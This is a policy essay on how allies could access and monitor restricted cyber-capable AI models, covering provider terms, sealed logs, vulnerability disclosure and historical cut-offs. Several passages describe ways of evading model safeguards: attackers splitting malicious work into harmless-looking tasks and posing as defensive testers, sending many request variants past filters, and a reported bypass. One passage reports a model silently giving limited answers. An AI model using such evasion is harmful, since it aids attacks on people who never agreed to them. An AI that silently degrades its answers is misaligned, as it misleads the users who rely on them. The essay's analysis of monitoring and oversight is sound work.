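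In the 2025 fiscal year the State Department started Blue Lantern checks on more than 390 arms exports or applications in 82 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable, down from over a third the year before. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was that someone refused to cooperate, while only five cases involved a lack of secure storage. The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose what to check, so the failure rate for all exports is probably lower. An unfavourable result doesn't prove that weapons went astray.

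Golden Sentry relies on staff at American embassies. For most equipment, they make at least one routine check a quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. For sensitive items, they inspect the storage site and check the items' serial numbers every year. One official told auditors that he always checked the seals on missile containers and examined the missile if a seal was broken.

The auditors were more critical of how problems were handled once discovered. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found 158 possible violations in the Defense Department's records. The State Department, which is supposed to investigate them, had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had assessed most of the others for reporting. Of 53 open cases, 23 were more than three years old. In one closed case, an adversary had reportedly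 obtained an American anti-tank missile, but the official responsible said he had never investigated it.

Governments that supply arms have reasons to overlook violations. A defence official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of harming relations with the host country. GAO examined 12 cases in detail and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the cases were under investigation.

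Misuse is also harder to detect than loss. In 2022 GAO found that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to show whether partners used weapons for authorised purposes. An inspector can count the missiles in a bunker but can't tell from the count where the missing ones were fired. In one case the State Department decided that a partner had not misused an aircraft, because the sales agreement had not clearly limited its use. India had benefited from similarly unclear terms.

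More staff and effort help with monitoring. The Intercept (2025) reports that early reviews criticised the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, but that later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks.

### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic have published terms for their restricted cyber programmes. Both rely heavily on whether users have permission to test a system, which is easier to check than their purpose in testing it. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limits customers to systems and data that they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. For its Red Team tier, Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

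Some acts are off limits even with permission. Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier. The English legal text on OpenAI's Romanian-language application page, *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, prohibits government customers from all offensive operations. These customers must also tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect that someone has misused their access.

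These terms make it harder for a national emergency team to use a model on behalf of hospitals and utilities. Anthropic treats this as "external use" and requires separate approval for each service. In a managed service, the team's staff may use the model, but the hospital can receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. OpenAI forbids customers from giving outside users access without its written consent, although its government terms cover protected infrastructure that a government has validated.

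The companies have good reason to be strict, because a customer's attack could harm people who never agreed to any terms. An ally could reply that its armed forces may lawfully conduct offensive cyber operations, and that a foreign company should not decide which ones. It could also object to unequal treatment, since Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the US Defense Department conduct cyber operations with its government models, with a human involved. Anthropic could answer that American courts and Congress can hold the Defense Department to account but have no such power over a foreign army. That is a reasonable ground for different terms, but the companies should state it openly.

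Both companies can also withdraw access at their sole discretion. Anthropic can do so if it sees activity that violates its policies. RUSI argues that shared industry standards would help companies too, because each now negotiates alone and has little leverage against a government that wants special terms.

### What a provider's logs can show

Besides filtering requests as they arrive, a provider can log requests and answers so that automated systems or staff can look for patterns later.

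Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is hard to detect from a single request. A user may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each looks like an isolated failure, but together they are clearly an attempt to defeat the filter. Spying and extortion campaigns can also spread across many requests, and a stolen login may be detectable only from a change in the account's behaviour. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default for its most capable models, including Mythos 5.2. Its staff cannot normally read them, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so if an automated system flags something. A tamper-proof log records their access.

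In late 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. The company said the attackers had split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model they were doing defensive security tests. A user's stated purpose is therefore weak evidence of how a model is being used, but a month of activity on one account can be strong evidence.

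Logs do not show what happens after a user copies an exploit to another machine, or whether the person who approved a test had authority over the target.

### Why an intelligence service would refuse

Suppose a British analyst asks a model to examine the software in a particular make of telephone exchange. A log of that request could reveal which country Britain is spying on. If the analyst uploads code from a British ministry, the log would expose the ministry's weaknesses. It may also contain information from another ally that the third-party rule bars Britain from passing on.

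A promise of confidentiality from the provider does not fully protect the ally's data. An American court can order an American company to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. A hacker or a dishonest employee might steal it. The ally also has to consider American intelligence agencies, which have intercepted the communications of friendly governments in the past.

Even without seeing the content of an agency's use, an observer can learn something from its timing and volume. If use triples on the night of a coup, for example, the observer may infer that the agency is interested in the coup.

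This conflict already arises in practice, because intelligence agencies use these models. Parts of the NSA had access to Mythos 5 until June 2026, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An allied agency would be giving its questions to a company under another government's authority, whereas an American agency at least works under the same laws as the company.

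### Checking without reading everything

One compromise is to use inspectors from the ally's own state. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner would be suitable, a senior judge whose staff already inspect the intelligence agencies' records. The inspectors could read a sample of sessions and tell the supplier only whether they had found a breach. No secret would leave the country, but the supplier would have to trust an official of the state it was checking. Nuclear suppliers don't rely on that trust alone. The EU has its own nuclear inspectors, but the IAEA also inspects EU countries.

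Sealed logs would give the supplier more assurance. The ally would keep an encrypted record of each session and send the provider a hash, a short code calculated from the record. If anyone later changed the record, the code would no longer match. The two sides would decrypt a record only when there was evidence of misuse, using separate keys so that neither could decrypt it alone.

Businesses already have access to parts of this arrangement, or soon will. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while automated systems look for misuse and warn the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version that also sends OpenAI the type and severity of each alert, but not the content. This difference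 matters when the customer is the suspect, because a ministry that ordered the misuse will not want to act on a warning the way a bank would if it were warned about a stolen password. OpenAI's approach is therefore the better starting point for allied governments, although even an alert's category and timing may be more than a spy agency wants to disclose.

How well sealed logs work depends on which ones the inspectors open. If an ally has N sessions, of which k involve misuse, and inspectors open n at random, the chance that they find at least one case of misuse is roughly:

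P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Suppose 20 of 10,000 sessions involve misuse. Inspectors who open 300 sessions at random have about a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If a filter flags 500 sessions, including 16 of the 20, and the inspectors open 300 of those, they are almost certain to find misuse. They would also expect to read about 290 innocent sessions, so the inspectors should be people the ally has cleared. They should also open a few unflagged sessions at random, since a skilled user may have learned to avoid the filter.

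A further option is to limit the types of task the model will perform, for instance by blocking exploit building, and keep no user content. Nuclear diplomacy offers a similar example. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, terms that American officials called the "gold standard". It is easier to check that a country has no enrichment plant than to check what it intends to do with one. However, a model's filter is less reliable than the absence of a plant, and blocking exploits would also stop defenders from confirming some flaws.

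A ministry or an emergency team would probably do best with task limits for routine work, and sealed logs and a cleared inspector for anything that involves exploits. Spy agencies could use a sealed copy of the model in their own country, but the supplier would still need an agreed way to check it.

### Can "defensive use only" mean anything?

The companies' permission rule works fairly well for live systems, because they usually have an owner who can say whether they agreed to a test. It works much less well for software that anyone can buy. A ministry can buy a firewall, legitimately test it in its own laboratory and find a flaw, with every logged request within the rules, and later use the flaw against another country that has the same firewall.

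Giving accounts only to defensive organisations may not prevent the models' use in attacks, because some of these organisations belong to agencies that also carry out offensive work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps hospitals and companies defend themselves, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The NSA both protects systems and breaks into them. Defensive and offensive staff can work in separate teams, but their director may want both teams to know about a valuable flaw.

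A more useful definition of defensive use would depend on what happens to a flaw after it is found. A defender reports it to the software's maker, fixes it or helps users protect themselves, while an attacker needs it to stay unpatched. The supplier could therefore define defensive use as finding flaws to get them fixed within a set time, and check whether they are reported. This would not catch an attack in the first few days after a flaw is found, but it would prevent an ally from quietly using the model to build a stockpile of unpatched flaws.

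### Who decides whether to disclose a flaw

Governments already have procedures for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies. The board weighs the danger to American networks against the flaw's value for spying, military operations and police work, and also considers commercial interests and foreign relations. The policy favours disclosure in most cases, and at least once a year the board must reconsider each flaw it has kept secret.

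Outsiders can check very little of this. The first public count included the 39 flaws the government disclosed in 2023, but not the number it kept. The rules also allow agreements with companies or foreign partners to restrict disclosure. GCHQ published a similar procedure in 2018 that exempts flaws a partner has already considered and then shared. One government can therefore keep a flaw secret because another decided to, without reviewing the flaw itself.

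OpenAI's terms permit responsible disclosure, and Anthropic's programme covers coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the maker time to prepare a patch. Neither company's terms require customers to report the flaws they find, so an ally could use a model sold for defence to find a flaw in a widely used phone and keep it secret for years.

A sharing agreement should make disclosure the default. The ally would report any confirmed flaw in common software within, say, 30 days, unless its own review board voted to keep it secret. The board would regularly tell the supplier how many flaws it had kept secret, and the agreement would cap that number. Disclosure by default would also keep the board's workload manageable when models find flaws quickly. The American board normally meets monthly and considers flaws individually, so it could not keep up if every agency submitted several hundred.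 It could manage if it reviewed only requests for secrecy.

Intelligence services would object that they can no longer use a flaw against a hostile state once it is disclosed. They could still keep flaws they found by other means, but an analyst who learns of a flaw from the model could tell a colleague where to look, and the colleague could then claim to have found it independently. Recording a hash of each finding when the model produces it would help an inspector spot suspicious coincidences, though it could not prove that the second discovery was dishonest.

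Allies are also unlikely to accept the rule unless American agencies follow it for flaws they find with the same models. Otherwise the United States could keep secret the flaws it finds in software its allies use, while requiring them to report every flaw they find in American products.

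## Cutting an ally off, and how allies respond

A partner that breaks the conditions on a shared technology can expect to lose access to it, but suppliers have also cut off partners that complied with them. In most past cases, the two sides had not agreed beforehand who could order the cut-off, how much warning the partner would get, or what would restore its access.

When a supplier cuts an ally off, the ally keeps the reports and designs it already has but immediately loses access to any model the supplier hosts. A provider can also withdraw part of a service without telling the user. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Anthropic apologised on 11 June 2026 after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently giving limited answers to people the company suspected of trying to copy its technology. A silent cut can be more dangerous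 than an open one, because an ally whose model had secretly become worse at finding flaws might wrongly conclude that its software was safe.

Access can also end without anyone deciding to cut the ally off. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, points out that some leading AI companies depend on huge investment and have fragile business models.

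### Britain and the McMahon Act

In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec to work together on the atomic bomb, and the next year they agreed to continue after the war. Both agreements were secret, and when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, few of its members knew of them. The law, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, ended nearly all nuclear sharing and made no exception for Britain. Churchill later said McMahon had told him there would have been no such Act if the senator had seen the Quebec agreement.

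Many in Congress wanted to keep the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. While they were considering the bill, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist also hardened opinion. But the Act set no security standard that Britain could meet to regain access.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it off Western Australia on 3 October 1952. Its scientists had learned a lot at Los Alamos but still had to repeat much expensive American work. Ministers might have wanted a British bomb even if sharing had continued, because they cared about the country's standing and doubted that America would always defend it, but the Act removed the main argument for waiting.

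A deal in January 1948 restored a little of the exchange. Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, and let the Americans have more uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. Talks on further cooperation stopped after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy in Britain's bomb project. Full cooperation returned only with the 1958 agreement, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

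If the US gives allies private assurances about AI models without showing them to Congress, a later law may override them, as happened with the Quebec agreement.

### Australia's leak

In the late 1940s, American codebreakers reading Soviet messages found that British planning papers had reached Moscow through Australia's Department of External Affairs. In mid-1948, the United States stopped sending Australia classified information. The cutoff worried Britain, which was developing missiles at a range in South Australia and wanted American help.

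The Americans and British did not want to reveal that they could read Soviet messages. When the head of MI5 flew to Australia to warn the prime minister, Ben Chifley, he used a cover story about the source, which left Australian ministers doubtful. Chifley still set up a new security service, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), in March 1949, with MI5's help. The United States then restored access in stages and had largely finished by the early 1950s.

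The ban worked because Australia had a specific weakness that it could fix. But hiding the evidence made the warning harder to believe and kept prosecutors from using the decoded messages against the suspects in court.

### New Zealand's refusal of a warship

In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government, led by David Lange, that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried them. In February 1985 Lange's government refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because it could not be sure the ship carried none.

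The United States cancelled joint exercises with New Zealand and cut off much of the military intelligence it had supplied. In August 1986 it suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, the two countries' treaty with Australia. New Zealand responded by writing its nuclear ban into law in 1987.

The break was less complete than it looked. In a 1996 book, the journalist Nicky Hager described how cooperation on signals intelligence continued through the dispute. New Zealand also opened an interception station at Waihopai in 1989, which gave it more to offer its partners. US leaders could punish New Zealand in public while the two countries' agencies kept the exchanges they found most useful.

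Neither government gave way on the original issue. New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001, and relations slowly improved. According to a leaked American cable, intelligence sharing fully resumed in August 2009, 24 years after the refusal. An American warship visited again in 2016, and the nuclear ban is still law.

### Ukraine's week without American intelligence

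On 28 February 2025 President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued in front of television cameras at the White House. Trump paused military aid on 3 March. Two days later the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg compared the pause to hitting a mule with a plank to get its attention. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed military aid and intelligence sharing the same day.

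One part of this pause closely resembles losing access to a hosted model. Ukrainian users had been getting commercial satellite images through an online system that the American company Maxar ran for the US government. The government suspended their accounts, which Maxar confirmed on 7 March. Ukraine kept the images it had already downloaded but could no longer get new images of Russian positions through the system.

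The military effect of the pause is hard to isolate. Russian troops recaptured the town of Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region, within days, and some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the missing intelligence. But Russian drones had been attacking Ukraine's only good supply road there for weeks. Reports also differed on whether American warnings of incoming missiles continued.

During the pause, France said it would continue to send Ukraine intelligence. In January 2026 President Macron said France now provided two thirds of Ukraine's foreign intelligence, whereas a year earlier the United States had provided the great majority. Outsiders cannot check the figure, and it does not measure the quality of the intelligence. If it is even roughly right, the one-week pause contributed to a lasting change of supplier.

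### Allies that send Washington less

Junior partners can also restrict what they share. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they sometimes withheld information they would once have shared with their American counterparts. They decided case by case, watching for political misuse of intelligence and for human rights violations. They also said working relations with the CIA and NSA remained good.

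The following month CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with the United States about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. Britain had earlier helped the US Coast Guard find and stop such boats and arrest their crews. In September the American military began destroying boats and killing the people on board, which British officials reportedly considered illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, dismissed the report and said nothing had hindered American operations.

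Both limits are narrow, and neither has a published end date. Neither government publicly demanded anything in return. A narrow limit lets an ally avoid taking part in conduct it objects to without risking the rest of the relationship, but it puts little pressure on the larger partner to change.

### Security failings and policy disputes

| Case | Who ordered it | Main cause | Time to full repair | What ended it |
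|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946 | Congress | Policy, hardened by a spy scandal | 12 years | Britain's own weapons and a change in the law |
| Australia, 1948 | US officials | Security | A few years, in stages | A new security service |
| New Zealand, 1985 | US administration | Policy | 24 years for intelligence | Cooperation elsewhere; neither side gave way |
| Ukraine, 2025 | US president | Policy | About a week | Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal |
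| Dutch and British limits, 2025 | Governments and their intelligence services | Policy | No announced end | Nothing yet |

Australia was cut off mainly over security, and it had the clearest way to regain access. The policy disputes ended differently. Ukraine gave in within days because soldiers' lives depended on the supply, New Zealand could wait for decades, and Britain spent heavily until it had something to trade. Security disputes are easier to settle because a country can fix a security weakness without giving up a policy its voters chose, but five cases are too few to show that security bans always end sooner.

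The order of 12 June 2026, which barred all foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fits neither type well. Officials gave security reasons, but allied governments had not caused the problem and could not fix it. The controls ended after Anthropic, an American company, built a new filter. In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that the harm to allies was a side effect of a domestic dispute, and that officials used export controls because they had no other tool as strong at short notice. If so, even an ally with perfect security and excellent relations with Washington could have lost access.

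### The open letter

The quickest organised protest came from security professionals. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that a letter led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June. The signatories included Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and the chief executive of the British security company Sophos. Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported that the number of signatures soon passed 100.

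The letter argued that the order took the best models from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Stamos said the alarm was about Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real, which helps defenders as well as attackers. The letter listed other models that could do the same, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7.

This argument is strong for Fable 5 but weaker for Mythos 5, because Stamos also said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack that ran by itself. The government could have accepted all of the letter's claims about Fable and still had grounds for keeping Mythos from some users.

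The order ended two weeks later, but it is unclear how much the letter contributed. Anthropic was negotiating with officials at the same time, and Commerce attributed the order's end to the company's security work.

### What allied leaders said

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but he thought it would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). On 15 June, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the cut-off as a further step towards making such interruptions normal. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called it another "wake-up call".

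*Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Austria had urged the EU to explore hosting the company. Using data centres in Europe would not free Anthropic from American export law, which applies to an American company wherever its machines are. Anthropic would have to move its ownership and its model weights, and the US government could try to block the transfer of the weights.

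The House of Commons science committee used the order in a report to show how exposed Britain was. The committee advised that the government could not rely on allies for technological sovereignty, Computer Weekly reported. It also criticised the government's view that Britain could gain enough leverage by being strong in one part of AI without owning all of it.

### European and British models

Sovereign AI projects are those that a country or bloc would control itself. Most of the ones that look like responses to the June order began before it.

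On 2 December 2026 seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the countries as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The laboratory has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and governments will add computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

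EFAI appears to continue a plan that France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January that the laboratory would launch in late March, and the think tank CFG also expected a launch in the first quarter. If this is the same project, it started more than half a year before the order and launched eight months late, so the order did not create the plan, though it may have helped to attract countries or money.

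The EU's planned AI "gigafactories", very large data centres, have a similar history. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) dates their legal framework to the beginning of 2026. On 30 July the Commission invited bids to build seven gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was offering €10 billion in public money and hoped to attract €20 billion more from investors. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would be American. Washington could therefore restrict the chips.

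National projects also predated the order. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, had asked for early applications to its competition for new AI laboratories by 11 January. The British company Cosine presented plans for a model named Lumen Sovereign at the start of London Tech Week, a few days before the order. City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* lists BT, HSBC and BAE Systems among the model's supporters and says Cosine will train it entirely on British infrastructure.

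Europe replaced some American software that summer. The German Marshall Fund reports that France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was dropping the American data company Palantir for a French firm, ChapsVision, and that its German counterpart also changed supplier. But agencies usually take longer than a fortnight to choose a new data system, and nobody has linked either decision to the order.

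For the time being, however, allies wanted American cyber-capable models on more dependable terms. After the cut-off, ENISA started testing Mythos 5, Britain lobbied to get its evaluators readmitted, and NATO took up OpenAI's model. The Commission's July action plan on AI and cybersecurity acknowledged that the leading capabilities came mainly from outside the EU, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*. The plan also proposed formal ways of getting secure access to them.

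### A multinational developer

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think countries such as Sweden should escape this dependence together. In their proposal, a small group of mid-sized economies would pool computing power, energy, researchers and data to build advanced models, and admit more members later. Members would have guaranteed access and a say in how the developer trained and tested its models. They consider the say as important as the access, because access alone gives a country no influence over whether a model is safe.

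The main limit is computing power. Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing capacity in operation as the United States. Newer techniques let data centres in several countries work on one training run, but they would not add any chips, and nobody has demonstrated the most promising of them at the scale of the largest models.

Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years, with more than half going on about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. Leicht admits the figures could be well off but thinks they are of the right order of magnitude. EFAI's initial funding is about 0.25% of that total, and all seven gigafactories at their minimum size would together have less than a quarter of that number of chips.

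Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members of a coalition, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. Washington could offer one member new data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. To prevent this, Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money and equipment at the start, in a form they cannot take back.

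A rough calculation shows what kind of cut-off could justify such a project. Suppose p is the chance of a cut-off in any year, d its length in days and h the harm per day. The expected harm per year is:

E = p × d × h

With a 10% yearly chance of another 18-day cut-off, an ally would lose an average of 1.8 days of access a year. A project costing $125 billion a year would have to prevent about $69 billion of harm per lost day to pay for itself, which is more than the EU's economy produces in a day. The risk of another short cut-off therefore cannot justify the project. An ally would have to justify it by the risk of cut-offs that last for years, by military need, or by income from the models.

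Cheaper preparations make sense even when the risk of losing access is much lower. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running advanced models on local machines, recording the possible loss of access in national risk registers, and negotiating guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. They also think a country with limited money gets more protection today from basic security than from training its own advanced model, since the attacks documented so far mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

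### Whether buyers will turn to Chinese models

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so neither Washington nor Beijing can cut off a user who has downloaded one. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026) made this argument in a Hong Kong newspaper 12 days after the order. According to the German Marshall Fund, Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. They were therefore a more realistic replacement for Fable 5, the public model, than for Mythos 5, the restricted one.

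There is evidence that use of Chinese models grew in 2026, but little evidence that the order caused the growth. Wang's commentary *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (2026) says that the programming company Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and Thomson Reuters all rebuilt products on Chinese open-weight models, partly because they feared losing access to American ones. But Cursor released its model in March, three months before the order. ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) attributes the growing popularity of Chinese models in the United States to their low cost and efficiency.

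European companies were already spreading their risk too. Sputnik's *美国对人工智能的限制促使欧洲企业分散风险* (2026) reports that executives from Siemens, Renault and Orange told a Paris trade fair that they used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in Western quarrels. The fair took place only days after the order, so the companies must have adopted most of those models before the order.

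Legal restrictions could make Chinese open-weight models an unreliable fallback. The US government has reportedly considered restricting them at home, and *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nearly 200 startups opposed a ban. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if Washington also persuaded its allies to stop using these models, it would control both a country's main supply and its backup. A defence ministry would also have to check that a Chinese model had not been designed to miss certain flaws, which is hard to test.

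### The case for a fast off-switch

The White House said little in defence of the June order. A spokesman, Kush Desai, described it as part of an effort to "balance" innovation and national security, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that unauthorised access to restricted models, as well as the bypass, helped prompt the order.

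Officials could have made a stronger case for the power to withdraw access quickly. If a government must give 30 days' notice before closing a stolen account, the thief can keep using it during that time. A supplier may not know at first which accounts are affected, and may have to suspend many users while it finds out. The power can also benefit allies, because it makes granting access less risky, and Washington might have shared less without it.

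It can be a source of influence as well. Ukraine accepted the ceasefire proposal within a week of losing American intelligence.

Critics answer that this influence shrinks each time a government uses it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the sudden removal of America's best models showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own AI export programme. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares the order to the Snowden leaks, which Cameron Kerry dealt with as acting commerce secretary in 2013. President Obama reassured Americans then that a surveillance programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but European judges still struck down two agreements on transferring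 data to the United States.

Satellite navigation is the best historical support for the critics. Europe feared that the United States might deny it the GPS signal, and in 2002 it approved its own system, Galileo, which began offering services in 2016. Europeans still use GPS, usually in receivers that read both signals, but the United States can no longer leave them without a signal and has lost the leverage that came with that ability.

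Six months after the June order, nothing comparable has happened with cyber-capable models. Allies complained and then went back to asking for access, because they had no equal alternative. That supports Washington's view that it can risk interrupting access occasionally. But Galileo took 14 years and the British bomb six, so the lack of a rival model after six months proves little. Allies also have some leverage. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea hold key positions in making the chips that American models run on, much as Britain once had a claim on uranium that Washington needed.

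### Withdrawal in steps

Most of this disagreement concerns broad cut-offs without warning. A government can keep a fast switch for emergencies and still promise notice in a policy dispute, as long as it does not use the first for the purposes of the second. An access agreement could set out these steps:

| Step | Who may order it | Notice | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze one account | Provider | None; reasons within a day | The ally secures or replaces the login |
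| Block one type of task, such as building exploits | Provider or supplier government | None in an emergency; reasons within three days | A fix that both sides have tested |
| Withhold new versions | Supplier government | 30 days | The ally meets a written condition |
| Close all access | A named senior official | 90 days, or none after proven misuse by the ally's government | Joint review at fixed dates |

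The periods are only suggestions, but every emergency step should lapse after a week or two unless the official renews it in writing, so that someone has to defend the measure again once the first alarm has passed. Under rules like these, Anthropic could have immediately blocked the reported bypass of Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, but officials would have needed a separate reason to deny allied emergency teams access to Mythos 5.

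Washington would object that it cannot always show its evidence, as it could not show Australia the decoded messages in 1948. It could instead brief one cleared official from the ally, who would tell the ally's government whether the reason for the cut-off was genuine. The supplier should keep sending urgent warnings and patches during any cut-off.

No agreement can stop a president from ignoring it or Congress from passing another McMahon Act. Allies therefore need to rehearse working without the model and decide in advance who would check suspected flaws by hand and which older or weaker model they would use in the meantime.

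## How long a restriction keeps its value

Other developers keep catching up, so an ally that loses access to a restricted model can fall back on an older or weaker one. That progress also limits what a restriction can achieve, because an access tier keeps a dangerous ability from attackers only until they can get it elsewhere. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, the tier mainly restricts defenders who follow the rules.

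### The lag up to July 2026

In July 2026 the British testing body AISI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, whose makers don't release the weights. It gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, allowed five attempts at each, and looked for the earlier closed model with a similar score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between open and closed models as time for defenders who already have the best closed models to prepare.

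GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that it matched Opus 4.6. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

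It cautioned that open models might not repeat the larger jump Mythos Preview made in April, and the next test suggested that repeating it would take them some time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The best American models built exploits that could run an attacker's commands for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 built none. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

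Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give an attacker about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Open models can make repeated attempts cheap. AISI estimated that one long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, but average scores still understate what an attacker can do by trying repeatedly.

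The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for the weak exploit scores. The US science adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training on its answers would have done little to improve Kimi K3's ability to write exploits. If that explanation is right, the public model's filters also helped protect the restricted model.

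### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the model during the delay and that Z.ai then published the weights for anyone to use.

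*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%. In the government testers' July results, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, Kimi K3 32% and the leading American models 76%. Different testers produced these numbers, so the comparison is rough, but GLM-5.3 apparently closed much of the gap within weeks.

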